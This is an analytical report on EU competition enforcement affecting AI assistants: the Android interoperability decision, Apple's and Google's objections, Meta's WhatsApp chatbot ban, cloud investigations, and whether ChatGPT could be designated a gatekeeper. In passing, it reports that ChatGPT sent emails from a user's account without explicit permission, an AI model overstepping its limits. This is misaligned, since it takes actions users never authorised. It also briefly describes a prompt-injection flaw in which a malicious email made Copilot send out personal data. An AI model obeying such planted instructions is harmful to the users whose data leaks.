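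Google still has considerable discretion. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary, it can require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which no simple test can settle. Google also approves the independent certifiers, appoints the body that hears appeals, and can suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users severe and immediate harm. OpenAI had warned the CMA about technical requirements that turn into tests of eligibility, and certification could become one. OpenAI can probably bear the cost of certification more easily than a start-up can.

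The Commission had taken a stricter line in its March 2025 decision on how Apple must open its iPhone software to other companies' connected devices, writing that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over who benefits from interoperability. The commentary favours the explanation that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than connected devices. It also points out that outsiders will find it harder to check Google's compliance. The draft would have required Google to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports, but Google now has to do so routinely only for the final report on each feature.

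### Objections from Google and Apple

Apple (2026) responded to the draft on 13 May, before the Commission had announced any certification scheme. It complained that the draft relied on consent screens alone, although people cannot keep track of what many apps are allowed to do across a phone. Certification partly answers this objection, but it does not cover the long press of the home button. In one of Apple's most concrete examples, a malicious app opened this way over a banking app could display a false login page, using a screenshot of the real app to make the page convincing.

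Apple also warned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an assistant reads. In January 2026, security researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant send out a user's personal data.

Google's objections concern the final measures. Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that unvetted apps could get continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, and that scammers will persuade victims to waive certification. They also want Google to have the final say on certification, because outside certifiers could admit assistants "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". But Google can approve the certifiers and revoke certificates, which is hard to reconcile with that description. Twelve cybersecurity specialists signed their statement. Several work for testing or certification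 companies, which could profit from stricter certification, though this does not make their warnings wrong.

The Commission relies on user consent and existing law, including the EU's data protection rules and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. It refused Google's request to restrict the other six features because rivals will get only the same access as Google's own services, but Google may ask again. Equal access addresses competition concerns well but security concerns less well. As Bologa points out, a user may understand why an assistant needs to listen to a conversation but be unable to judge whether it will keep the recording safe.

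Well-known assistants can also exceed their instructions. Bologa cites a researcher's report in *Nature* that ChatGPT sent emails from the researcher's account without explicit permission after being told only to "continue".

Apple proposed that rival assistants send their requests to a trusted agent within the operating system, which would carry out the permitted ones. This would expose less data, but the platform owner would decide which of its competitors' requests to fulfil and how well.

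Apple argued that Article 6(7) covers only existing features that the gatekeeper's own services use, and that the draft required Google to create new ones. It also objected that rivals would get free access to on-device models that had cost billions of dollars to develop. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the decision covers models that Google already makes accessible to other companies.

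In April, Google called the draft an "unwarranted intervention" that would drive up costs, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. The Commission replied that the measures require no new hardware and that Google cannot pass the work of implementing them on to phone makers.

Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it was appealing against both July decisions (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). The EU's General Court will now consider the case. As of early December, Google's draft certification terms were still due on 1 February.

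### The case for acting early

Scott Morton argues that the Commission should not wait for proof that Google has harmed competition among assistants. In search, Google paid Apple and Android phone makers for default placement, which deprived rivals of the queries they needed to improve. Authorities in Europe and the United States spent more than a decade trying to correct this, largely without success. Scott Morton sees Gemini's privileges on Android as the same strategy in a new market. Most people carry only one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has no other good way to reach them.

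The weak point of this argument is that the harm is a prediction. Scott Morton acknowledges that competition among AI services is arguably stronger today than it was in search when Google signed its first exclusive contracts, and ChatGPT has grown very large without Gemini's privileges. But the measures would do less harm if the prediction proves wrong than a failed antitrust case would if the prediction proves right, provided that the security safeguards work.

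Scott Morton also expects the decision to draw AI companies to Europe, since it assures them of access to users. This is less convincing, because a company in San Francisco gets the same access to European phones.

### What the decision leaves out

In its August 2025 newsletter, OpenAI asked for a ban on exclusive defaults and pre-installation deals. The Android decision contains no such ban. Phone makers can still pre-install apps, choose the initial defaults and sell that promotional space. But defaults should matter less, because Google cannot restrict the 11 features to the default assistant. The decision also does not change Google's EU choice screen for search.

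The measures apply only to Android, not to Microsoft's Windows or Meta's rules for chatbots on WhatsApp, and Apple stressed that they have no legal effect on its devices. Article 6(7) does bind Apple, but this decision does not specify what it requires for assistants on iPhones. Apple agreed in January 2026 to base its new AI models on Gemini, and Scott Morton wants the Commission to investigate whether that partnership could close iPhones to rival assistants. In June, Apple delayed its new version of Siri in the EU and blamed the DMA.

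Google could respond in a similar way. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a technology blog post, suggests that Google might withdraw Gemini's special privileges in Europe to avoid sharing them. ChatGPT would then compete with Gemini on equal terms, but it still could not book a taxi.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI took part in the consultation on the draft. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* especially invited responses from companies that offer AI services on Android, a group that includes OpenAI. As in the search data case, the Commission showed the contributions to Google but did not publish them. Apple released its own response, and the think tank ITIF released its response as *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026). OpenAI appears not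 to have released one. The Commission also met regularly with interested companies during the case but did not name them in its public account.

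## Antitrust and cloud investigations, and OpenAI's own position

The decisions on search data and Android specify duties that Google already had under the DMA. In late 2025 the Commission also opened two antitrust cases about AI, one against Google and one against Meta, where it must prove an abuse of dominance. It began examining whether the DMA should cover large cloud services as well. OpenAI had a commercial interest in all of this work, but publishers, smaller chatbot companies and cloud customers pressed for it more visibly.

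### Google's use of publishers' and YouTube content

On 9 December 2025 the European Commission announced an investigation under Article 102 into how Google obtains content for its AI products. In *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, the Commission says it will examine whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and video creators, or gives itself privileged access to their work, putting rival AI developers at a disadvantage.

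The Commission suspects that Google builds the answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode from publishers' articles without paying properly or letting publishers refuse. The case also concerns YouTube, because Google may be training its own models on uploaded videos while YouTube's policies bar rival developers from doing the same (Sinico, 2025, *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*).

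The YouTube part closely matches the complaint in OpenAI's August 2025 newsletter that platforms reserve data from their other products for training their own AI. But the Commission could end the unequal treatment by restricting Google, without giving OpenAI access to the videos.

OpenAI could both benefit and suffer from the publishers' part. Google would lose an advantage over ChatGPT if it had to pay publishers for articles or let them refuse their use. But ChatGPT also answers questions from web pages that its users may then never visit, so a rule that publishers win against Google could become a model for claims against OpenAI.

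The known complainants are all on the publishers' side, and there is no sign that OpenAI was involved. The Independent Publishers Alliance complained in the summer of 2025, before OpenAI met Ribera's cabinet. The European Publishers Council followed in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google Faces EU Antitrust Challenge From Publishers Over AI* (2026). Google responded to the opening of the case by saying that the complaint "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever", Fortune (2025) reported.

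In June 2026 Google announced a way for publishers to keep their content out of its AI search features without losing their place in ordinary results. The Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about it in July, with answers due by 28 August. According to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), the Commission asked publishers whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. Their answers could determine whether Google faces a fine.

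On 29 October, despite the opt-out, five French publishing and online business groups announced a further complaint about the launch of AI Overviews and AI Mode in France that July, saying that publishers still lacked effective control over the use of their content. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, noted that the groups had not published the complaint and that their statement contained no traffic figures, so outsiders cannot yet judge the evidence. The investigation was still open then, and it has no legal deadline. An opt-out would leave the YouTube question unresolved even if publishers welcomed it.

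### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The WhatsApp case concerns distribution, and it affected OpenAI directly. Companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users through an interface that Meta opened to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. AI developers used it to offer chatbots that people could message like any other contact. According to Schrepel's (2026) analysis of the Commission's full decision, *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, the assistant Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta charged nothing for the chatbots' replies.

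On 15 October 2025, Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. The ban applied immediately to new chatbots and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones, which left Meta AI as the only assistant on WhatsApp. The Commission opened an Article 102 case on 4 December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026.

Meta replaced the ban on 4 March with a fee of 4.9 to 13.2 cents per message, depending on the recipient's country. At those rates, a conversation with twenty replies would cost the chatbot's developer between about €1 and €2.65. In April the Commission told Meta that it regarded the fee as equivalent to the ban.

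On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days. The order is an interim measure, which the Commission can impose when it sees an infringement at first sight and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The Commission rarely uses this power. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that, before this order, it had last done so in 2019. The order lasts until the Commission finishes the case, or until June 2029 at the latest.

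The legal reasoning in the WhatsApp decision is new. Since a 1998 judgment called *Bronner*, a dominant company has generally been free to keep rivals off its infrastructure unless they cannot compete without it. OpenAI could hardly have passed that test, because ChatGPT is already successful through its own app and website. But in February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto software for cars, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test does not apply to infrastructure that a company developed for others to use. According to Schrepel, the WhatsApp decision is the first in which the Commission has relied on that judgment. Because Meta had built the interface for other businesses and had let AI assistants use it, the Commission did not have to show that the assistants needed WhatsApp to compete.

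The Commission also held that Meta could not claim that free access would weaken its incentive to invest, since it had already chosen to invest and to open the interface. This reasoning is persuasive for WhatsApp as it stands, but it could make companies more reluctant to open their next platform. Schrepel also notes that the Commission had never before ordered a price of zero under Article 102, and that the decision does not settle what fee would be lawful.

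Meta said it would appeal. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reported Meta's complaint that the Commission had let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it. OpenAI does benefit, and it could afford a fee more easily than a start-up could. But the order only restores terms that Meta had chosen itself, and an exception for large companies would have excluded one of Meta AI's main competitors.

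Meta's statement shows that OpenAI benefited from the order, but not that OpenAI asked for it. GDN Online names the complainants as The Interaction Company of California, which makes an assistant called Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival. Ribera, however, said that half of the complainants were American AI companies, and only one of these three is American. If she was counting exactly, there must have been at least one more American complainant. It could have been OpenAI, but there is no other evidence that it was. Meta announced its ban three weeks after OpenAI met Ribera's cabinet, so the ban could not have prompted OpenAI's complaints at that meeting unless OpenAI already knew of Meta's plan.

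The Commission published the full decision in October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. These findings are provisional, and in November the Commission had not yet decided whether Meta had broken the law.

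### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

In its remarks to Ribera's cabinet, OpenAI mentioned cloud computing as well as apps. Eight weeks later, on 18 November 2025, the Commission opened three market investigations into cloud services under the DMA. In two, it is considering whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure as gatekeepers, even though neither meets the law's numerical thresholds. In the third, it is examining whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud services. When it opened the investigations, the Commission listed possible problems such as obstacles to interoperability, limits on customers' access to their own data, the bundling of services and unbalanced contracts.

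The European Commission can open a market investigation without a complaint, and doing so does not accuse a company of breaking the law. The Commission's *DMA Review* says that a broad group of participants in the 2025 consultation had wanted the Commission to designate the major cloud providers, partly because companies need cloud services to train and run AI models. This is enough to explain the investigations without any influence from OpenAI, and there is no sign that OpenAI requested them.

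OpenAI is a very large customer of both Microsoft and Amazon. In October 2025 it committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. A few days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Its ability to divide orders of this size between suppliers gives it bargaining power that most businesses lack. Easier switching between cloud providers would probably help smaller AI developers more than OpenAI, although it would also help OpenAI sell to businesses whose data and software are already on Azure.

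In its April 2026 review of the DMA, the Commission described the investigations as ongoing. The law sets targets, not strict deadlines, of 12 months for decisions on designation (November 2026) and 18 months for the report on whether the duties are suitable (May 2027).

### Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI

When the press reported the September 2025 meeting, OpenAI said the Commission was already reviewing specific agreements between companies. It did not identify them in the statement Reuters reported, but the Commission had publicly described two such agreements, and OpenAI was a party to one of them.

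On 9 January 2024, the Commission said it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's roughly $13 billion investment in OpenAI under EU merger law. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had become a public issue in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered him a job and OpenAI reinstated him within days. Merger law applies only if one company gains lasting control over another, which it can do without buying a majority of the shares.

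On 28 June 2024, Margrethe Vestager, Ribera's predecessor, announced that the Commission could not treat Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger because Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis. She said the Commission would continue to examine the partnership under the rules against anticompetitive conduct. The Commission had sent several large technology companies questions about their AI agreements in March, the same month OpenAI met the head of DG Competition. It was now asking Microsoft whether exclusivity clauses in its agreement with OpenAI could harm competitors.

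Vestager also said the Commission was asking about Google's agreement with Samsung to pre-install a small version of Gemini on some Samsung phones. That agreement fits OpenAI's statement better, because OpenAI was describing how large platforms carry their existing market positions into AI. But the phrase could also cover OpenAI's own contract with Microsoft. If so, OpenAI supported its concerns by citing an inquiry that was partly into OpenAI itself. The questions about that contract do not appear to have led to a formal case, and the two companies had renegotiated their agreement by October 2025.

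### Ribera's meetings with company heads

Ribera met Altman in San Francisco on 24 March 2026, and on the same trip met the chief executives of Google, Meta and Amazon. Little is public about what they discussed. The transparency rule of December 2024 covers commissioners' own meetings, so the Commission should have summaries of these meetings.

The Commission was then investigating each of the other three companies. Google faced the content case and the two DMA proceedings, Meta was defending its WhatsApp fee, and Amazon was waiting to learn whether the DMA would cover its cloud service. They had at least as much reason as OpenAI to want Ribera's attention, and they got it on the same trip.

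The meeting with Altman came too late to have prompted any of these cases. It could in principle have affected later steps, such as the June order to Meta, but the Commission had already told Meta in February that it might impose interim measures, and Meta introduced its fee before the trip.

### Whether the DMA should apply to ChatGPT

OpenAI may eventually have to comply with the DMA, the law it wants the Commission to enforce against others. The Open Markets Institute, a Washington anti-monopoly think tank, has called on the Commission to designate OpenAI as a gatekeeper. To do so, the Commission would have to classify ChatGPT as one of the types of service listed in the DMA, which do not include chatbots or AI models.

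The DMA category closest to ChatGPT is the "virtual assistant", defined as software that processes requests or questions and, on that basis, provides access to other services or controls connected devices. Lawmakers had products like Siri and Alexa in mind. ChatGPT does what the definition describes when it sends an email from someone's account or books a taxi through another company's app, but arguably not when it only writes an essay, since that gives no access to other services. The Android decision should make it easier for ChatGPT to do tasks in other apps, which would strengthen the case for treating it as a virtual assistant.

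ChatGPT might also count as a search engine, since the Commission accepted in the search data case that chatbots with web search can. If the Commission later designated ChatGPT on that basis, OpenAI would have to share its own search data with competitors. The Commission's August 2026 designation of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act does not require this, because that law concerns illegal content and risks to society.

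The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and one of its services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. OpenAI's valuation easily meets the size test, and ChatGPT's EU user numbers for 2026 far exceed the monthly user threshold. But for 2024, OpenAI reported only about 11 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, so ChatGPT could not yet have met the three-year condition as a search engine. If the Commission treated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, it would count everyone who used the chatbot for any purpose. The business users would be developers who offer their software through ChatGPT, and their number would be hard for outsiders to estimate.

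After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the thresholds, as it may do with Azure and Amazon Web Services. If a company's position is not yet entrenched but is expected to be soon, the law allows the Commission to impose only some of the duties. This might suit OpenAI, because the Commission could act early without treating ChatGPT as if it were as entrenched as Google Search.

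The case for designation is that the reasons for regulating Google could soon apply to OpenAI. People who have a long history with one assistant have a reason to stay with it, and businesses may come to depend on that assistant to reach them. If designated as a gatekeeper for a virtual assistant, OpenAI would have to let users take their data elsewhere. It would also have to give other companies the same access to features ChatGPT controls as it gives its own services. This second duty comes from Article 6(7), which the Commission used to open Android to ChatGPT.

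However, ChatGPT's rapid growth does not prove that its position will last. Google can promote Gemini through Android and Search, and Meta can promote its assistant through WhatsApp, while OpenAI controls no comparable phone system or messaging service. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the market for AI assistants as one that new entrants can still contest. Designating OpenAI now could burden one of the companies best placed to challenge the existing gatekeepers.

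OpenAI's dependence on other platforms is a weaker defence. Meta reaches most of its users through phones whose software Apple or Google controls, but the Commission still designated it a gatekeeper in 2023. The important question is whether other businesses depend on ChatGPT to reach their customers. The evidence that they do is much weaker than the evidence that ChatGPT is popular.

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) concluded that the DMA did not need amending, although a sizeable group of respondents had asked for changes. The Commission promised to assess further whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, but did not name ChatGPT. It had not yet designated any service in that category. It also said it would consider using its existing DMA powers to update gatekeepers' duties for AI. The current duties already apply to AI features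 that are part of a designated service, such as AI Overviews in Google Search.

In December 2026, the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. These investigations concern AI safety rules, not competition.
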